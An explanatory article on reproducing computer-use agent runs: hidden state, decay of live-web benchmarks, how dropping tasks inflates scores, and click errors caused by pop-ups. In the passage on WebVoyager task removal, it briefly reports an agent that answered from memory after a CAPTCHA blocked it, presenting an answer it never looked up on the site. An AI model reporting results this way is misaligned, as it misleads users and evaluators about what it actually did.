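# Reproducing the conditions of a computer-use agent's run when websites and system state change

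## What does it take to recreate the conditions of an agent's run?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by taking in screenshots and producing clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. This lets it work on ordinary websites and desktop programs that weren't designed for automation. Researchers measure these agents by giving them tasks and counting how many they complete. A run is one attempt at one task, from the starting state to the last action. A trace, which many papers call a "trajectory", is the record of a run, and usually contains screenshots, actions and the agent's own text.

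People return to a finished run because they doubt its score, want to know why the agent failed, or want to test a newer model on the same problem. To do this, they need to recreate at least some of the run's original conditions, but the software has often changed by then.

As a running example, an agent is asked to find the cheapest electric kettle on a shopping site, with a capacity of at least 1.5 litres and delivery by Friday, and to report its name and price. The agent searches for kettles, sets a capacity filter, sorts by price, opens a few product pages to check delivery dates, and reports a kettle at £24.99.

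### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a loop in which an application sends the model a task and a list of available actions. The model replies with one or more actions, such as a left click at certain coordinates. The application carries them out in a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) and sends back the results, including new screenshots. The loop repeats until the model replies with plain text instead of an action. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's documentation describe the same loop.

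A trace may not include an image of the screen after every action. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let the model return several actions at once. In Anthropic's version, only the screenshot and zoom actions have to return an image, and for a click the application may return just "OK". So the agent can click the search box, type "kettle", press Enter and take a screenshot, and the trace will hold four actions and one image. If a suggestion menu popped up partway through and changed the query, no image will show it. More generally, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) note in *Desktop-Delta Bench* that the user, the agent or the system may have changed the desktop several times between two screenshots.

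### Why a screenshot does not fix the state

Researchers usually describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. Four of its parts matter here.

- The state, sₜ, is every fact about the environment at step t that affects what happens next, visible or not. The environment is everything the agent acts on: browser, operating system, applications, remote servers and accounts.
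- The observation, oₜ = Ω(sₜ), is the part that reaches the agent. For Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *WEBLICA*, a system for training web agents, it consists of a screenshot of 1280 × 720 pixels and the page's address.
- The action, aₜ, is what the agent does. Since one screen is not enough to go on, the agent normally chooses from the whole history of screens and actions, as *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026) explains.
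- The transition rule, T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), gives the probability of each possible next state.

An environment is deterministic if each action in a given state can lead to only one next state, the definition used in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). Real software is at best close to deterministic. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) treats a virtual machine as "mostly-deterministic", while *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes transitions as often random and attributes this to network delays, pages whose content is generated as they load, and hidden application state. Hidden state differs somewhat from the other causes because it can make a program look random to anyone who sees only the screen, even if the program follows fixed rules.

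*Lost in Recovery* (2026) represents each state as a pair, a hidden component and an observation. It defines a trace as the sequence of observations and actions, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on, so the trace leaves out the hidden component of each state.

Suppose the results page lists the £24.99 kettle with delivery by Friday. In state s, the warehouse has nine of them. In state s′, another customer bought the last one two seconds ago and the page has not refreshed. The screenshots are identical, so Ω(s) = Ω(s′), and nobody can tell the two states apart from the screenshot alone. When the agent clicks on the kettle, it gets a product page with a buy button in s, but a notice that the item is unavailable in s′.

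*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) uses the term "state aliasing" for cases where two histories end on the same screen but the same next action leads to different results. It collects 800 verified pairs from real Android apps, in which the histories differ in where a file is, what the clipboard holds, how a list is ordered or when a timer runs out. A program that predicts the next screen from only the current screen and the action must predict the same result for both histories, so it cannot be fully right about both. According to the paper, the unavoidable error equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probability distributions of the two outcomes, which measures how far apart they are and is above zero whenever they differ. Pillai and colleagues point out that on the desktop, a saved and an unsaved file may differ on screen by one character in the title bar.

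A full history helps more than a single screen, but it doesn't capture everything that affected the run. In the Android pairs, the hidden difference arose earlier in the same history, so a careful reader could in principle work it out from the trace. The kettle's stock can't be recovered that way, because other people changed it on a server the agent never saw.

Hidden state can also cause agents to fail during a run. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 88 of 335 failures to a mismatch between the agent's understanding of the interface and the live interface. In one of these failures, the screenshot showed the target, but another window was on top of it and received the click.

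### The layers of state

Parts of the state are stored in different places and controlled by different people. In the table, an ordinary trace means screenshots, actions and the agent's text.

| Layer | In the kettle task | What an ordinary trace keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Page content | Listed kettles, prices, order of results | The visible part, at the moments of the screenshots |
| Browser session | Cookies, login token, basket | Only what shows on the page |
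| Server database | Price and stock of every kettle | The few values that reached the screen |
| Account | Delivery address, membership, past purchases | Perhaps a name or postcode in the page header |
| Operating system | Browser version, fonts, clipboard, other windows | Whatever happens to be visible |
| Clock | Which date "Friday" means; the cut-off for delivery | Sometimes a time stamp for each step |
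| Network | Speed, apparent country, blocks and limits | A half-loaded page or an error, if a screenshot caught it |
| Model's random sampling | Which of several plausible actions the model picks | The action it picked, not the random draw behind it |

Some software logs more than this. AgentLab, the experiment tool in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), stores the benchmark version, package versions, code revision, operating system version and a time stamp with each set of runs. These records are useful, but they cover only the tester's system, and the tester has no access to the shop's. The same paper lists time zone, default language, location and advertisements among the factors that still make runs on live sites differ.

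Some of the variation is deliberate. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) names A/B tests (in which a site shows different visitors different versions of a page), personalisation, rate limits and defences against bots. Two kettle runs that start in the same second from two accounts may therefore get different layouts or a different order of results. Kar and colleagues found that time stamps and session tokens inside the browser's requests also change from one visit to the next. Shoppers wouldn't notice these changes, but they make it harder to match an old request to a new one.

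An agent's run also depends on the model's sampling, which lies outside the environment. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), ten test websites generate all their data from a fixed seed, and the same action in the same state always gives the same next state and screen. Exact repetition still isn't guaranteed for the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic host, because the companies' servers may introduce differences, though the paper reports low variance across repeated runs. The BrowserGym paper notes that a provider may also update a commercial model without changing its version name.

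### Four things people call "reproducing" a run

**Restoring the state** means returning the environment to how it was, usually at the start of the run. For the kettle task, this requires that day's catalogue, prices and stock, the same account, address and cookies, and a clock set to the same date. On a live shop, the tester can save the browser and the machine but has no copy of the database. Live tasks also become outdated. *WebForge* (2026) cites a count in which 12% of sampled tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, expired within a year.

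A tester who controls the whole environment can save a snapshot of it and reload it later. The environment record in *CoArena* (2026) contains a snapshot of the desktop before the first action, a hash of the snapshot (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), the instruction and a grader. CoArena publishes the record only if the failed run's actions reproduce the failure in that environment and a successful reference run passes. When no snapshot exists, *Trace2Eval* (2026) infers a coding agent's starting environment from the trace, repeats the recorded tool calls, and repairs the environment where the results differ from the recorded ones. This kind of reconstruction can match the original environment only in the parts that the calls touched.

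Once the state is restored, a tester can look up facts about that moment, such as which kettle was the cheapest. But a restored state can have a matching fingerprint and still be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a benchmark in which tools fail at random, then continued from each with a fixed script that used no model. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The snapshots had identical fingerprints, but they lacked the current position in the stream of random numbers that decided which tool calls would fail. Five copies of the same state always behaved identically, so comparing copies with each other would have missed the fault, which appeared only in comparison with the original run. Saving the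 position removed every divergence.

A script can replay a run's recorded clicks and keystrokes in their original order without using the model. This requires a complete record of the actions and an environment similar enough for each one to reach its intended target. If a shop now puts an advert above its search results, the list moves down and the click meant for a £24.99 kettle opens a different one. A replay can therefore show whether the environment still responds as it did. AgentLab includes an agent that repeats an old run's actions and displays the differences between the old and new inputs. The first few steps are the most informative because two executions can diverge quickly after an early difference.

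Replaying a run shows little about the agent's skill. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) wrote a script that repeats successful action sequences without taking any input from the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in a virtual machine, the script had a success rate of 71.1%, compared with 70.6% for the model whose runs it copied.

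How often a replay succeeds depends a good deal on what one compares. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 70 of 94 recorded coding-agent runs replayed exactly, and most of the others printed values that change every time. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents operate through code rather than a screen. When they compared printed output, database changes and the verdict, 42 replays matched on all three. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 did. Much of the gap came from the expiry times in login tokens. On database changes and the verdict alone, 66 replays matched without the reset and 70 with it. On the verdict alone, 70 matched in both cases.

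The loosest of these comparisons is not always the right one, and even the strictest can miss a difference. Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request to two reconstructions that had passed every check. Both gave the same reply, but their databases then held different data, again because of the random-number generator. Anyone replaying the kettle run also has to decide which differences matter, and can probably ignore a new session token but cannot ignore a new price.

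**Running the agent again** means giving the model the same instruction, settings and starting state, and leaving it free to act differently. D'Oro and colleagues distinguish action stochasticity, where the agent chooses differently on an identical screen, from environmental variability, where the data, layout or starting screen differs. A single rerun on a live shop mixes the two. If only the second run reports a kettle at £22, the shop may have cut the price, the agent may have missed it the first time, or the provider may have changed the model.

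Running the agent many times from a restored state holds the environment fixed and gives an estimate of how reliably the agent solves that particular problem. Continuations from the restored state should produce the same range of outcomes, equally often, as continuations from the original state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this equality of distributions. It is a weaker requirement than exact replay because individual runs do not have to match the original step by step, but checking it takes repeated runs. Even when the requirement is met, the reruns show what the agent tends to do and may not reveal why it made its choice in the original run.

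**Judging the old record again** requires the trace and a verifier, but no environment. A verifier is a program, model or procedure that decides whether a run succeeded. The saved evidence limits how reliable the verdict can be. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three verifiers for web tasks. One reads screenshots and the final answer but not the actions, another reads the actions and a selection of screenshots but not the answer, and the paper's own verifier reads all three. From the kettle trace, a verifier could confirm that the reported kettle holds 1.7 litres, that its page listed Thursday delivery and that the agent had sorted by price. It could not determine whether a cheaper kettle was listed on a results page that the agent never opened.

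A judge that sees only the trace may also blame the agent for a failure in the environment. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) describes a scheduling task in which the agent had to wait for a friend's reply. From the trace alone, a model acting as judge concluded that the agent had given up early. It reversed its verdict when the environment's records showed that the agent had waited the full 180 seconds and the environment had never delivered a reply. *EnvOS* (2026) archives evidence during each run so that separate code can check the verdict afterwards.

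## How quickly do tasks on live websites stop being repeatable?

Suppose a tester returns to the kettle task six months after the first run. The shop may have moved its capacity filter, so the recorded clicks miss it, although a person could still find a kettle in a minute. It may have dropped delivery dates from its product pages, so nobody can complete the task as written. Or the clicks and the task may both still work, but the cheapest kettle now costs £21.99, making the tester's reference answer (the one treated as correct) out of date.

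The recorded actions, the task and the reference answer can expire separately. Live-web benchmarks are sets of test tasks on public websites that the testers do not control. Researchers measuring decay in these benchmarks have counted different combinations of these three kinds of expiry, which is partly why their figures differ so much.

### Why the same task changes between runs

Tasks most commonly stop being repeatable because a site's content changes. Shops update prices and stock, and statistical offices publish new figures, often without changing the page layout. An agent that takes the same steps as before then reports a different answer.

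A redesign can break recorded actions even when the site's content stays the same. This affects clicks stored as screen coordinates, but also those stored as selector paths, which locate an element by its position in the page's code and fail when developers rearrange that code. In *WebCanvas*, a framework for testing agents on live sites, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) preferred to check which web address an agent had reached, because a layout change often leaves the address intact. Sites also remove features, which may leave no route to an answer.

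Besides A/B tests and personalisation, a visitor's location can change what a site shows. For *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), two annotators audited all 643 tasks of WebVoyager, a widely used live-web benchmark covering 15 websites. The paper notes that ESPN's homepage shows or hides sports such as ice hockey depending on the visitor's location, that Amazon changes its language, and that visitors in the EU get cookie banners that others may not. Of the 11 WebVoyager evaluations the paper compares, only three had a known location (India for two, the United States for one).

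A task can stop being repeatable even if the website never changes, because its wording can depend on the date or time. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates. One of them, a search for a hotel in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024, became impossible once those dates had passed. The answer to a request for locksmiths that are "open now" depends on the hour and the time zone.

Testers usually move old dates forward, but in different ways. The Agent-E team added eight months. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) added three years to the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks. Akkil and colleagues wrote a script that sets dates relative to the day of the run, so the Bali stay always begins 20 days after the run.

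These choices affect the difficulty, because some calendars make an agent click through one month at a time. They can also change what the task means. One WebVoyager task is to find a hotel in Paris for "the weekend of March 3-5, 2024". Those dates ran from Sunday to Tuesday in 2024, and in 2027 they run from Wednesday to Friday. Relative dates keep the number of calendar clicks roughly constant, but two runs a week apart involve different nights at different prices.

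Finally, websites block visitors that look automated. In two full runs of WebVoyager by Pham-Dinh and colleagues, 93% of the 86 attempts on Cambridge Dictionary ended with the agent reporting a bot check. On each of the other 14 sites, at most 2.4% of attempts did. Blocking depends on the tester's network and recent behaviour. On another benchmark, the same team found that bot checks became more frequent as one address sent more requests, so they left two minutes between runs on the same site. A tester who repeats a task many times in an afternoon may therefore cause later runs to be blocked.

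### How small changes add up over a long trace

If each recorded action still works with probability p, independently of the others, a trace of n actions replays in full with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.98 and n = 30, this is 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55, so nearly half of all 30-action traces would break. Replaying 90% of them would require p ≈ 0.9965.

If the site changes as much again over the next period of the same length, p falls to 0.98², or about 0.96, and the chance of a full replay falls to about 30%.

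The 55% figure assumes that actions break independently, but one change to a website tends to break many actions together. If 2% of sites shut down and the rest stay exactly as they were, the average action still works with probability 0.98, but 98% of the traces replay in full. If instead no trace contains more than one broken action, 30 × 2% = 60% of the traces fail and only 40% replay. The same per-action figure is compatible with a replay rate anywhere between 40% and 98%, so the 55% is a rough guide.

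The formula also covers only the recorded actions. A replay may fail even though another route to the kettle still exists, or succeed even though the price at the end has changed.

### How much decay researchers have measured

Two groups have audited Mind2Web's tasks on real websites. Pan and colleagues checked 780 tasks about a year after Mind2Web's release, and their audit is the source of the 12% figure that *WebForge* cites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 tasks before building a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web.

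*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) gives a more recent count. It describes an agent that came second in a competition on the WebRetriever benchmark, which has 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites. The competition tasks ask for answers that a grader can check exactly. Han looked at the 100 competition tasks that the organisers had made public.

| Audit | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 780 Mind2Web tasks, none with time-sensitive wording | The task no longer applied to the live site | 96 tasks (12%) |
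| Xue and colleagues | 650 Mind2Web tasks, chosen at random | The task was invalid, or its recorded solution was outdated | 47% |
| Han, answers | 100 public WebRetriever tasks | The reference answer was outdated, or used a different definition | 13 tasks |
| Han, access | The same 100 tasks | Han's network could not reach the site | 16 tasks |

The first two rows aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that decay sped up. If 12% of tasks expire in a year and the rate stays constant, about 23% would expire in two years, roughly the age of Mind2Web when Xue and colleagues checked it. They found twice that share, but they counted outdated solutions as well as invalid tasks, and some tasks with an outdated solution may still have had another route to the answer. They also drew from the whole of Mind2Web, while Pan and colleagues had first excluded tasks that mentioned specific dates or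 times, which are the most likely to expire.

*WebCanvas* provides a second estimate. Pan and colleagues discarded the expired tasks and another 142 that were ambiguous or hard to check, then maintained the remaining 542. They made 18 repairs in three months, or 3.3% of the set, which would come to about 13% in a year. Needing a repair is less serious than expiring, so the agreement with the 12% may be partly luck. Still, the repairs suggest that even a freshly checked set needs attention within months.

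Han's 13 tasks are ones where the problem lay in the reference answer. In some, the website had published new data, while in others the benchmark and the agent used different definitions, such as global warming potential over 100 years and over 20 years, and that disagreement may have existed from the start. So fewer than 13 of the answers had expired through drift, though there could be more among the unreachable sites. The categories are also approximate and overlap a little. Even so, WebRetriever dates from 2026, so the answers were probably only months old, and they expired quickly compared with the Mind2Web figures. A likely reason is that the tasks require specific values from sources such as statistical portals, which can update a figure without changing anything an agent clicks on. An exact-match grader then fails an agent for reporting the current value.

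The 16 unreachable sites are a different kind of loss. A tester on another network might reach some of them, and might fail to reach others that Han could open. A check for blocking is valid only for the network and period in which it was made. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection when they built Online-Mind2Web, which had 300 tasks on 136 sites. In 2026, Pham-Dinh and colleagues still had to set aside nine of those sites, with 20 of the tasks, because at least half of the attempts on each site ended at a bot check or a similar barrier. Google Shopping stopped all eight attempts, and the retailer Target stopped three of four.

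Pan and colleagues also compared agents on saved pages and on live sites, using the same 40 tasks. On the saved pages, MindAct, a model trained in 2023 on saved Mind2Web pages, got 44% of steps right, compared with 28% for GPT-4. On the live sites, MindAct reached 26% of the required milestones and GPT-4 reached 41%. The two settings use different measures and the sample is small, so drift may account for only part of the reversal. Even so, the reversal shows that a good score on old copies is weak evidence of how well an agent will perform on the current web.

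### What removing expired tasks does to a score

Testers who find an expired task usually delete or rewrite it. Browser Use reported its WebVoyager score after removing 55 tasks as "impossible", according to Akkil and colleagues, who consider many of them merely difficult. They also report that Skyvern removed 8 tasks and Convergence removed 3. Google's Project Mariner and OpenAI's Operator also left out tasks, but did not state how many.

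The reported scores can be converted to the full set of 643 by assuming that the agent would have failed every removed task:

| Agent | Reported score | Tasks kept | Score out of 643 if every removed task failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | 588 | 81.4% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 85.8% | 635 | 84.7% |
| Convergence | 82% | 640 | 81.6% |

Browser Use falls from first place to last. The assumption is harsh, particularly if many of the 55 tasks were feasible, but the reported numbers alone cannot rule it out. The agents' makers also judged success differently. Browser Use manually reviewed only the runs that its automatic evaluator had marked as failed or unknown, so the review could raise the score but not lower it.

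Rewriting a task is harder to notice than deleting it because the number of tasks stays the same. For example, Skyvern changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars. The new task is easier because an agent may have to go through several pages of results to find a perfect rating.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues give enough detail to work out the effect of removal exactly. They cut WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536 in three steps:

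- They removed 48 tasks that two earlier projects had treated as impossible.
- They removed all 43 remaining tasks on Cambridge Dictionary because of the bot checks.
- They removed 16 tasks that they had run with the original 2023–24 wording, which another team had since updated.

The one agent they ran on the full set was a variant of their main agent with a separate specialist for each group of skills. It scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks (388 successes) and 69.2% on the 536 they kept (371 successes). The difference of 17 successes matches the number of removed tasks that the model judge had accepted as successes. Removing the 107 tasks raised the score by 8.9 points with no change to the agent.

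More generally, let N be the number of tasks, r the number removed, s the score on the full set and s′ the score on the removed tasks. The score then rises by

r / (N − r) × (s − s′).

Here s′, the success rate on the removed tasks, is 17/107, or 15.9%, so the score rises by 107/536 × (60.3 − 15.9) ≈ 8.9 points. If the agent had done as well on the removed tasks as on the rest, the score would not have changed. That nearly happened on Online-Mind2Web, where the same agent went from 25.7% on 300 tasks to 26.1% on the 280 that remained. Those scores are 77 and 73 successes, so the judge had accepted 4 of the 20 removed tasks, close to the agent's usual rate.

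The 17 accepted WebVoyager tasks are hard to explain, because an agent should not be able to pass a task that is impossible or blocked. Few of them can come from the dictionary, where only about six of the 86 attempts ended without a report of a bot check. Even some of those six could be misleading, because an agent can answer from memory when a site blocks it, as Han saw an early version of WebFovea do after it met a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs). The other accepted tasks must come mostly from the "impossible" group and the group with old wording. Some of these may have been feasible, and the judge may have passed some failed runs, since model judges make mistakes. If all 17 passes were mistakes, the agent's score on the full set would be 371/643, or 57.7%.

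The smaller set is still a reasonable choice, because Pham-Dinh and colleagues fixed it once, used it for every agent in their main comparison, and based each removal on the website or the task text. They also warn that their live-web scores are not comparable with scores on the full sets. But the smaller set makes differences between agents look larger. Their main agent beat the untrained baseline by 20.0 points on the 536 tasks, and if neither could solve any removed task, the lead on all 643 would be 16.7 points.

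Akkil and colleagues propose that benchmarks formally drop expired tasks and recalculate every earlier score without them, so that old and new agents are scored on the same tasks. This requires task-by-task results from the earlier evaluations, but they note that most teams have reported only an overall success rate.

Their own benchmark replaces much of the original. It has 535 tasks, names the website the agent must use, and swaps some easy questions for harder ones. People may solve CAPTCHAs for the agent, and testers may retry a run after an outage but not after the agent's mistake. OpenAI's Operator scored 68.6% on it, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. Because both the tasks and the rules changed, the 18-point gap does not isolate the effect of drift or any other single cause.

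### How maintainers keep a live benchmark usable

Pan and colleagues annotate a task by recording each action with its selector path, the value entered and the screen coordinates, and by marking "key nodes", the steps that every successful route must include. For a search for upcoming adventure films, these might be opening the right page, choosing the genre and sorting by popularity. Software replays the recorded actions on a schedule and reports any action or check that no longer works, and a person then looks at the task. Each repair took about half as much human effort as the original annotation.

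Replaying the recorded route catches broken routes with little effort, but it can miss a changed answer. If a key node only checks that the agent reached the right address, the replay passes even when the page there shows a new price. It also misses a site that breaks and recovers between two checks, or one that blocks other testers but not the maintainer's computer. A redesign may also break the recorded route while leaving the task possible, so a person has to check whether the task still works.

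Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026) recheck the requests in *PERSONATRAIL*, a benchmark of 2,524 requests that depend on a user's browsing history, before each round of testing. Each request comes from a template, such as finding a book in a certain genre, for which they have recorded several browsing sessions. They first replay the sessions and keep the request if at least three reach their recorded end pages. Otherwise, they give a capable model the request with the target filled in, and keep the request if the model can still complete it. If the model fails, they try to substitute a new target, such as another book in the same genre, and exclude the request if they cannot.

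Requiring three successful replays out of five is a more lenient check than requiring a single replay to succeed. If each session has eight actions and each action works with probability 0.98, one session replays successfully about 85% of the time, but at least three of five succeed about 97% of the time. The 97% figure assumes the sessions fail independently. If they all fail together, as they might after a redesign, it drops to 85%.

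The rule can miss the loss of a particular page that a request refers to, such as the page for the book the user viewed on 25 May. Yang and colleagues describe the replay test as applying to the template's sessions as a group, so the request would stay in the benchmark if three sessions could still reach other books.

A success in the model check shows that the task is possible, but its difficulty may have changed. The check can also remove feasible tasks that the model fails, probably the difficult ones, so the benchmark may become easier over time.

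**Versions and archives.** Yang and colleagues publish dated versions of their benchmark with a list of excluded requests. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar plan for KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which an agent gathers information from the web and turns it into a document, spreadsheet or presentation. The team has committed to regularly checking by hand 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose automatic graders rely on website data. If a website change significantly alters a task's difficulty, they will repair or replace the task, record the change as a new version, and archive the old one.

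An archived version preserves the instructions and grading scripts, so a reader can find out what an old score measured. Because it does not preserve the websites, someone who runs version 1 two years later tests the agent on the websites as they are then. Gill and colleagues decided against saving copies of the pages because this would limit the sources an agent could find. They also decided against using the Internet Archive because it limits request rates and often has broken copies of less popular sites.

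Gill and colleagues also try to write tasks whose answers appear on several websites and do not depend on the date. If one source closes or blocks the agent, the agent can use another, so these tasks remain usable after many changes that would end the kettle task. They modelled their maintenance policy on that of Mind2Web 2, a benchmark in which agents also combine information from several websites.

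However, individual runs become less repeatable because two agents may use different sources and encounter different problems. The approach also excludes much of what people want from a web agent. Xue and colleagues object that AssistantBench, an earlier benchmark restricted to questions with stable answers, cannot test tasks that need up-to-date information or end in an action instead of an answer. Models may also have already memorised stable facts. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the original WebVoyager tasks ask for well-known facts or for answers that a simple search would find. As a partial safeguard, KNOWS graders check the list of pages the agent visited to see whether the information could have come from them.

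Han suggests storing a time-stamped screenshot of the evidence with each reference answer, a small addition that would work with any of these methods. If an agent later reports a different figure, a maintainer could see whether the website's data had changed or the benchmark had used a different definition from the start.

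## What do pop-ups and other interruptions during a run do to repeatability?

An interruption, such as a cookie notice, a permission request or a lost connection, may last only a few seconds. It has gone by the time anyone reads the trace, and reloading the page may not bring it back, whereas a redesigned page is still there the next day for a tester whose replay fails to open and see what moved.

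A pop-up's effect also depends on when it appears relative to the agent's screenshot. Suppose a site always opens a notice three seconds after a page loads. If the agent takes its screenshot after two seconds, it plans its click without knowing about the notice. If the computer is busier in the next run and the screenshot comes after four seconds, the agent sees the notice and closes it.

### A consent dialog between the screenshot and the click

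In the kettle task, the agent takes a screenshot of the results page and decides to click the link to the £24.99 kettle at x = 640, y = 430. Before it clicks, a cookie consent dialog opens with its "Accept all" button directly over the link. The click presses "Accept all" instead, the dialog closes, and the next screenshot shows the same results page. The agent assumes its click missed and clicks the same place again, which opens the kettle's page.

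No screenshot in the trace shows the dialog. Someone reading the trace would see two matching screenshots and a repeated click, and might blame a slow page. If the button over the link had been "Manage options", a settings panel would have opened and appeared in a screenshot.

Now suppose a tester replays these clicks in a browser that has already stored the consent choice, so the dialog never opens:

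| Recorded action | Original run | Replay without the dialog |
|---|---|---|
| First click at (640, 430) | Presses "Accept all" | Opens the kettle's page |
| Second click at (640, 430) | Opens the kettle's page | Presses whatever is there on the kettle's page, perhaps "Add to basket" |

From the second click onwards, the replay performs every recorded action one step too late. Clearing the browser's cookies would not be enough to fix this, because a replay script doesn't call a model and so may send the first click before the dialog has opened. To repeat the original conditions, the script must wait as long as the model did, and the dialog must load at about the same moment.

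After an interruption ends, it can still affect the agent's decisions. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that interrupts agents on Android phones, and describes a run in which an app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. The agent noticed the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page. The search box now held only recommended keywords, but the agent's history still listed the typing as done. The agent pressed the search button without retyping the term, and the task failed.

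### The gap between observing and acting

Security researchers call this kind of problem "time of check to time of use". A program checks a condition, but the condition changes before the program acts on it. In the classic case, a program checks that it is allowed to open a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied the idea to AI agents that call tools through code. They examined 66 tasks, in areas such as banking and travel, that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. That figure counts tasks that could go wrong in this way, not actual failures. In the one environment where they timed it, the two calls were an average of 1.7 seconds apart.

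Agents that work through a browser usually wait longer, because the model has to interpret the page before each action. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, put a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds. They define the error as follows. Let s_c be the state when the agent observes the page, s_u the state when its action takes effect, and Bind(a, s) the thing that action a refers to in state s. The action goes wrong when

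s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The first condition alone does no harm, since a clock on the page may tick while the click still reaches the kettle's link. In the consent example, Bind(a, s_c) is that link and Bind(a, s_u) is the "Accept all" button. Jiang and colleagues found a naturally occurring case on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area an agent may be about to click.

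One study tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built to change on a schedule and on five real websites. Seven agents were misled by every change in which something appeared or moved, because they clicked at screen coordinates. The other three resisted these changes because they used selector paths or similar references, so a click either reached the intended link or failed. All ten went wrong when a price changed or a one-time code expired, because the intended button was still there but pressing it no longer did what the user wanted.

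One remedy is to check the page again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues wrote software that watches the page's code and layout while the model is thinking and cancels the action if they change. On OpenAI's sample agent, it prevented the error in all 14 cases, each run ten times, while a warning in the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. About 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click.

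Shortening the gap between a screenshot and the click that follows reduces the chance of an interruption in between. Suppose interruptions arrive at random, one every 20 minutes on average, and a run has 30 actions with 10 seconds of planning before each. The gaps total 300 seconds, and the chance that at least one interruption falls within them is 1 − e^(−300/1200), or about 22%. With gaps of 0.13 seconds, the total is 3.9 seconds and the chance is about 0.3%.

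However, the check cancels the action and alerts the user, so a harmless advertisement refresh can stop a run. Even when the check prevents an error, the task may remain unfinished.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar check for desktops, which takes a fresh screenshot just before each click. Deciding which differences matter is difficult. Comparing whole screens catches large pop-ups but also flags small animations. Comparing only the area around the click misses pop-ups elsewhere, and comparing lists of open windows misses a window that was already open but hidden. If the software also saved the fresh screenshot, the trace of the kettle run would show the dialog.

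### Kinds of interruption

Yang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Robust*, recorded volunteers' everyday use of 392 websites and Windows programs. They found seven common types of interruption: advertisements, cookie notices, login pages, CAPTCHAs, slow loading, lost network connections, and actions that get no response. In a trace, the consent example would look like an action that got no response. D-GARA's list for phones adds permission requests, low-battery and overheating warnings, crashes and freezes, and prompts to update an app or give feedback.

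For repeatability, it helps to sort these by what decides whether they appear:

| Interruption | What usually decides whether it appears | Can a tester bring it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie notice | The visitor's location and any stored choice | Usually, by clearing cookies and using the same location |
| Permission request | Whether the user has already answered it | Usually, by resetting the app's permissions |
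| Login prompt | The age of the session and the site's security rules | Often, by signing out, but perhaps at a different step |
| CAPTCHA | The site's bot detection | Not reliably |
| Advertisement | An outside advertising server | Rarely the same one at the same moment |
| Slow loading or lost network | The connection and the load on the servers | Only by simulating it |
| Crash or freeze | A fault in the app or the device | By forcing the app to close, unless the fault itself is repeatable |

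GUI-Robust contains 5,318 tasks, 200 of them with an interruption. The strongest agent in the test, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 21.6% of 302 ordinary tasks and 4.7% of 197 interrupted ones. The two sets contained different tasks, so some of the gap may come from the tasks rather than the interruptions. The three general-purpose models completed at most 1.3% of the ordinary tasks, so their scores could hardly drop on the interrupted ones.

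The dataset also consists of saved screenshots, and an agent passes only if every action matches the recorded one. A wrong action therefore fails the agent but doesn't lead to a different page. On one site, UI-TARS met a login page and chose to click the site's name. On the real site, that click would have sent it into a loop, which saved screenshots can't reproduce.

### Experiments that interrupt agents on purpose

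D-GARA interrupts agents while they use real Android apps. Its benchmark has 152 tasks in eight apps, and words on the screen trigger the interruptions. In a navigation app, for example, a location request opens when at least three of the Chinese words for "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine" are present. Accepting the request takes the agent to the phone's settings, while refusing it closes the app.

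Chen and colleagues report success rates, which convert exactly into numbers of tasks:

| Model | Solved without interruption | Solved with interruption | Solved only without | Solved only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 (80.3%) | 104 (68.4%) | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 105 (69.1%) | 92 (60.5%) | 35 | 22 |
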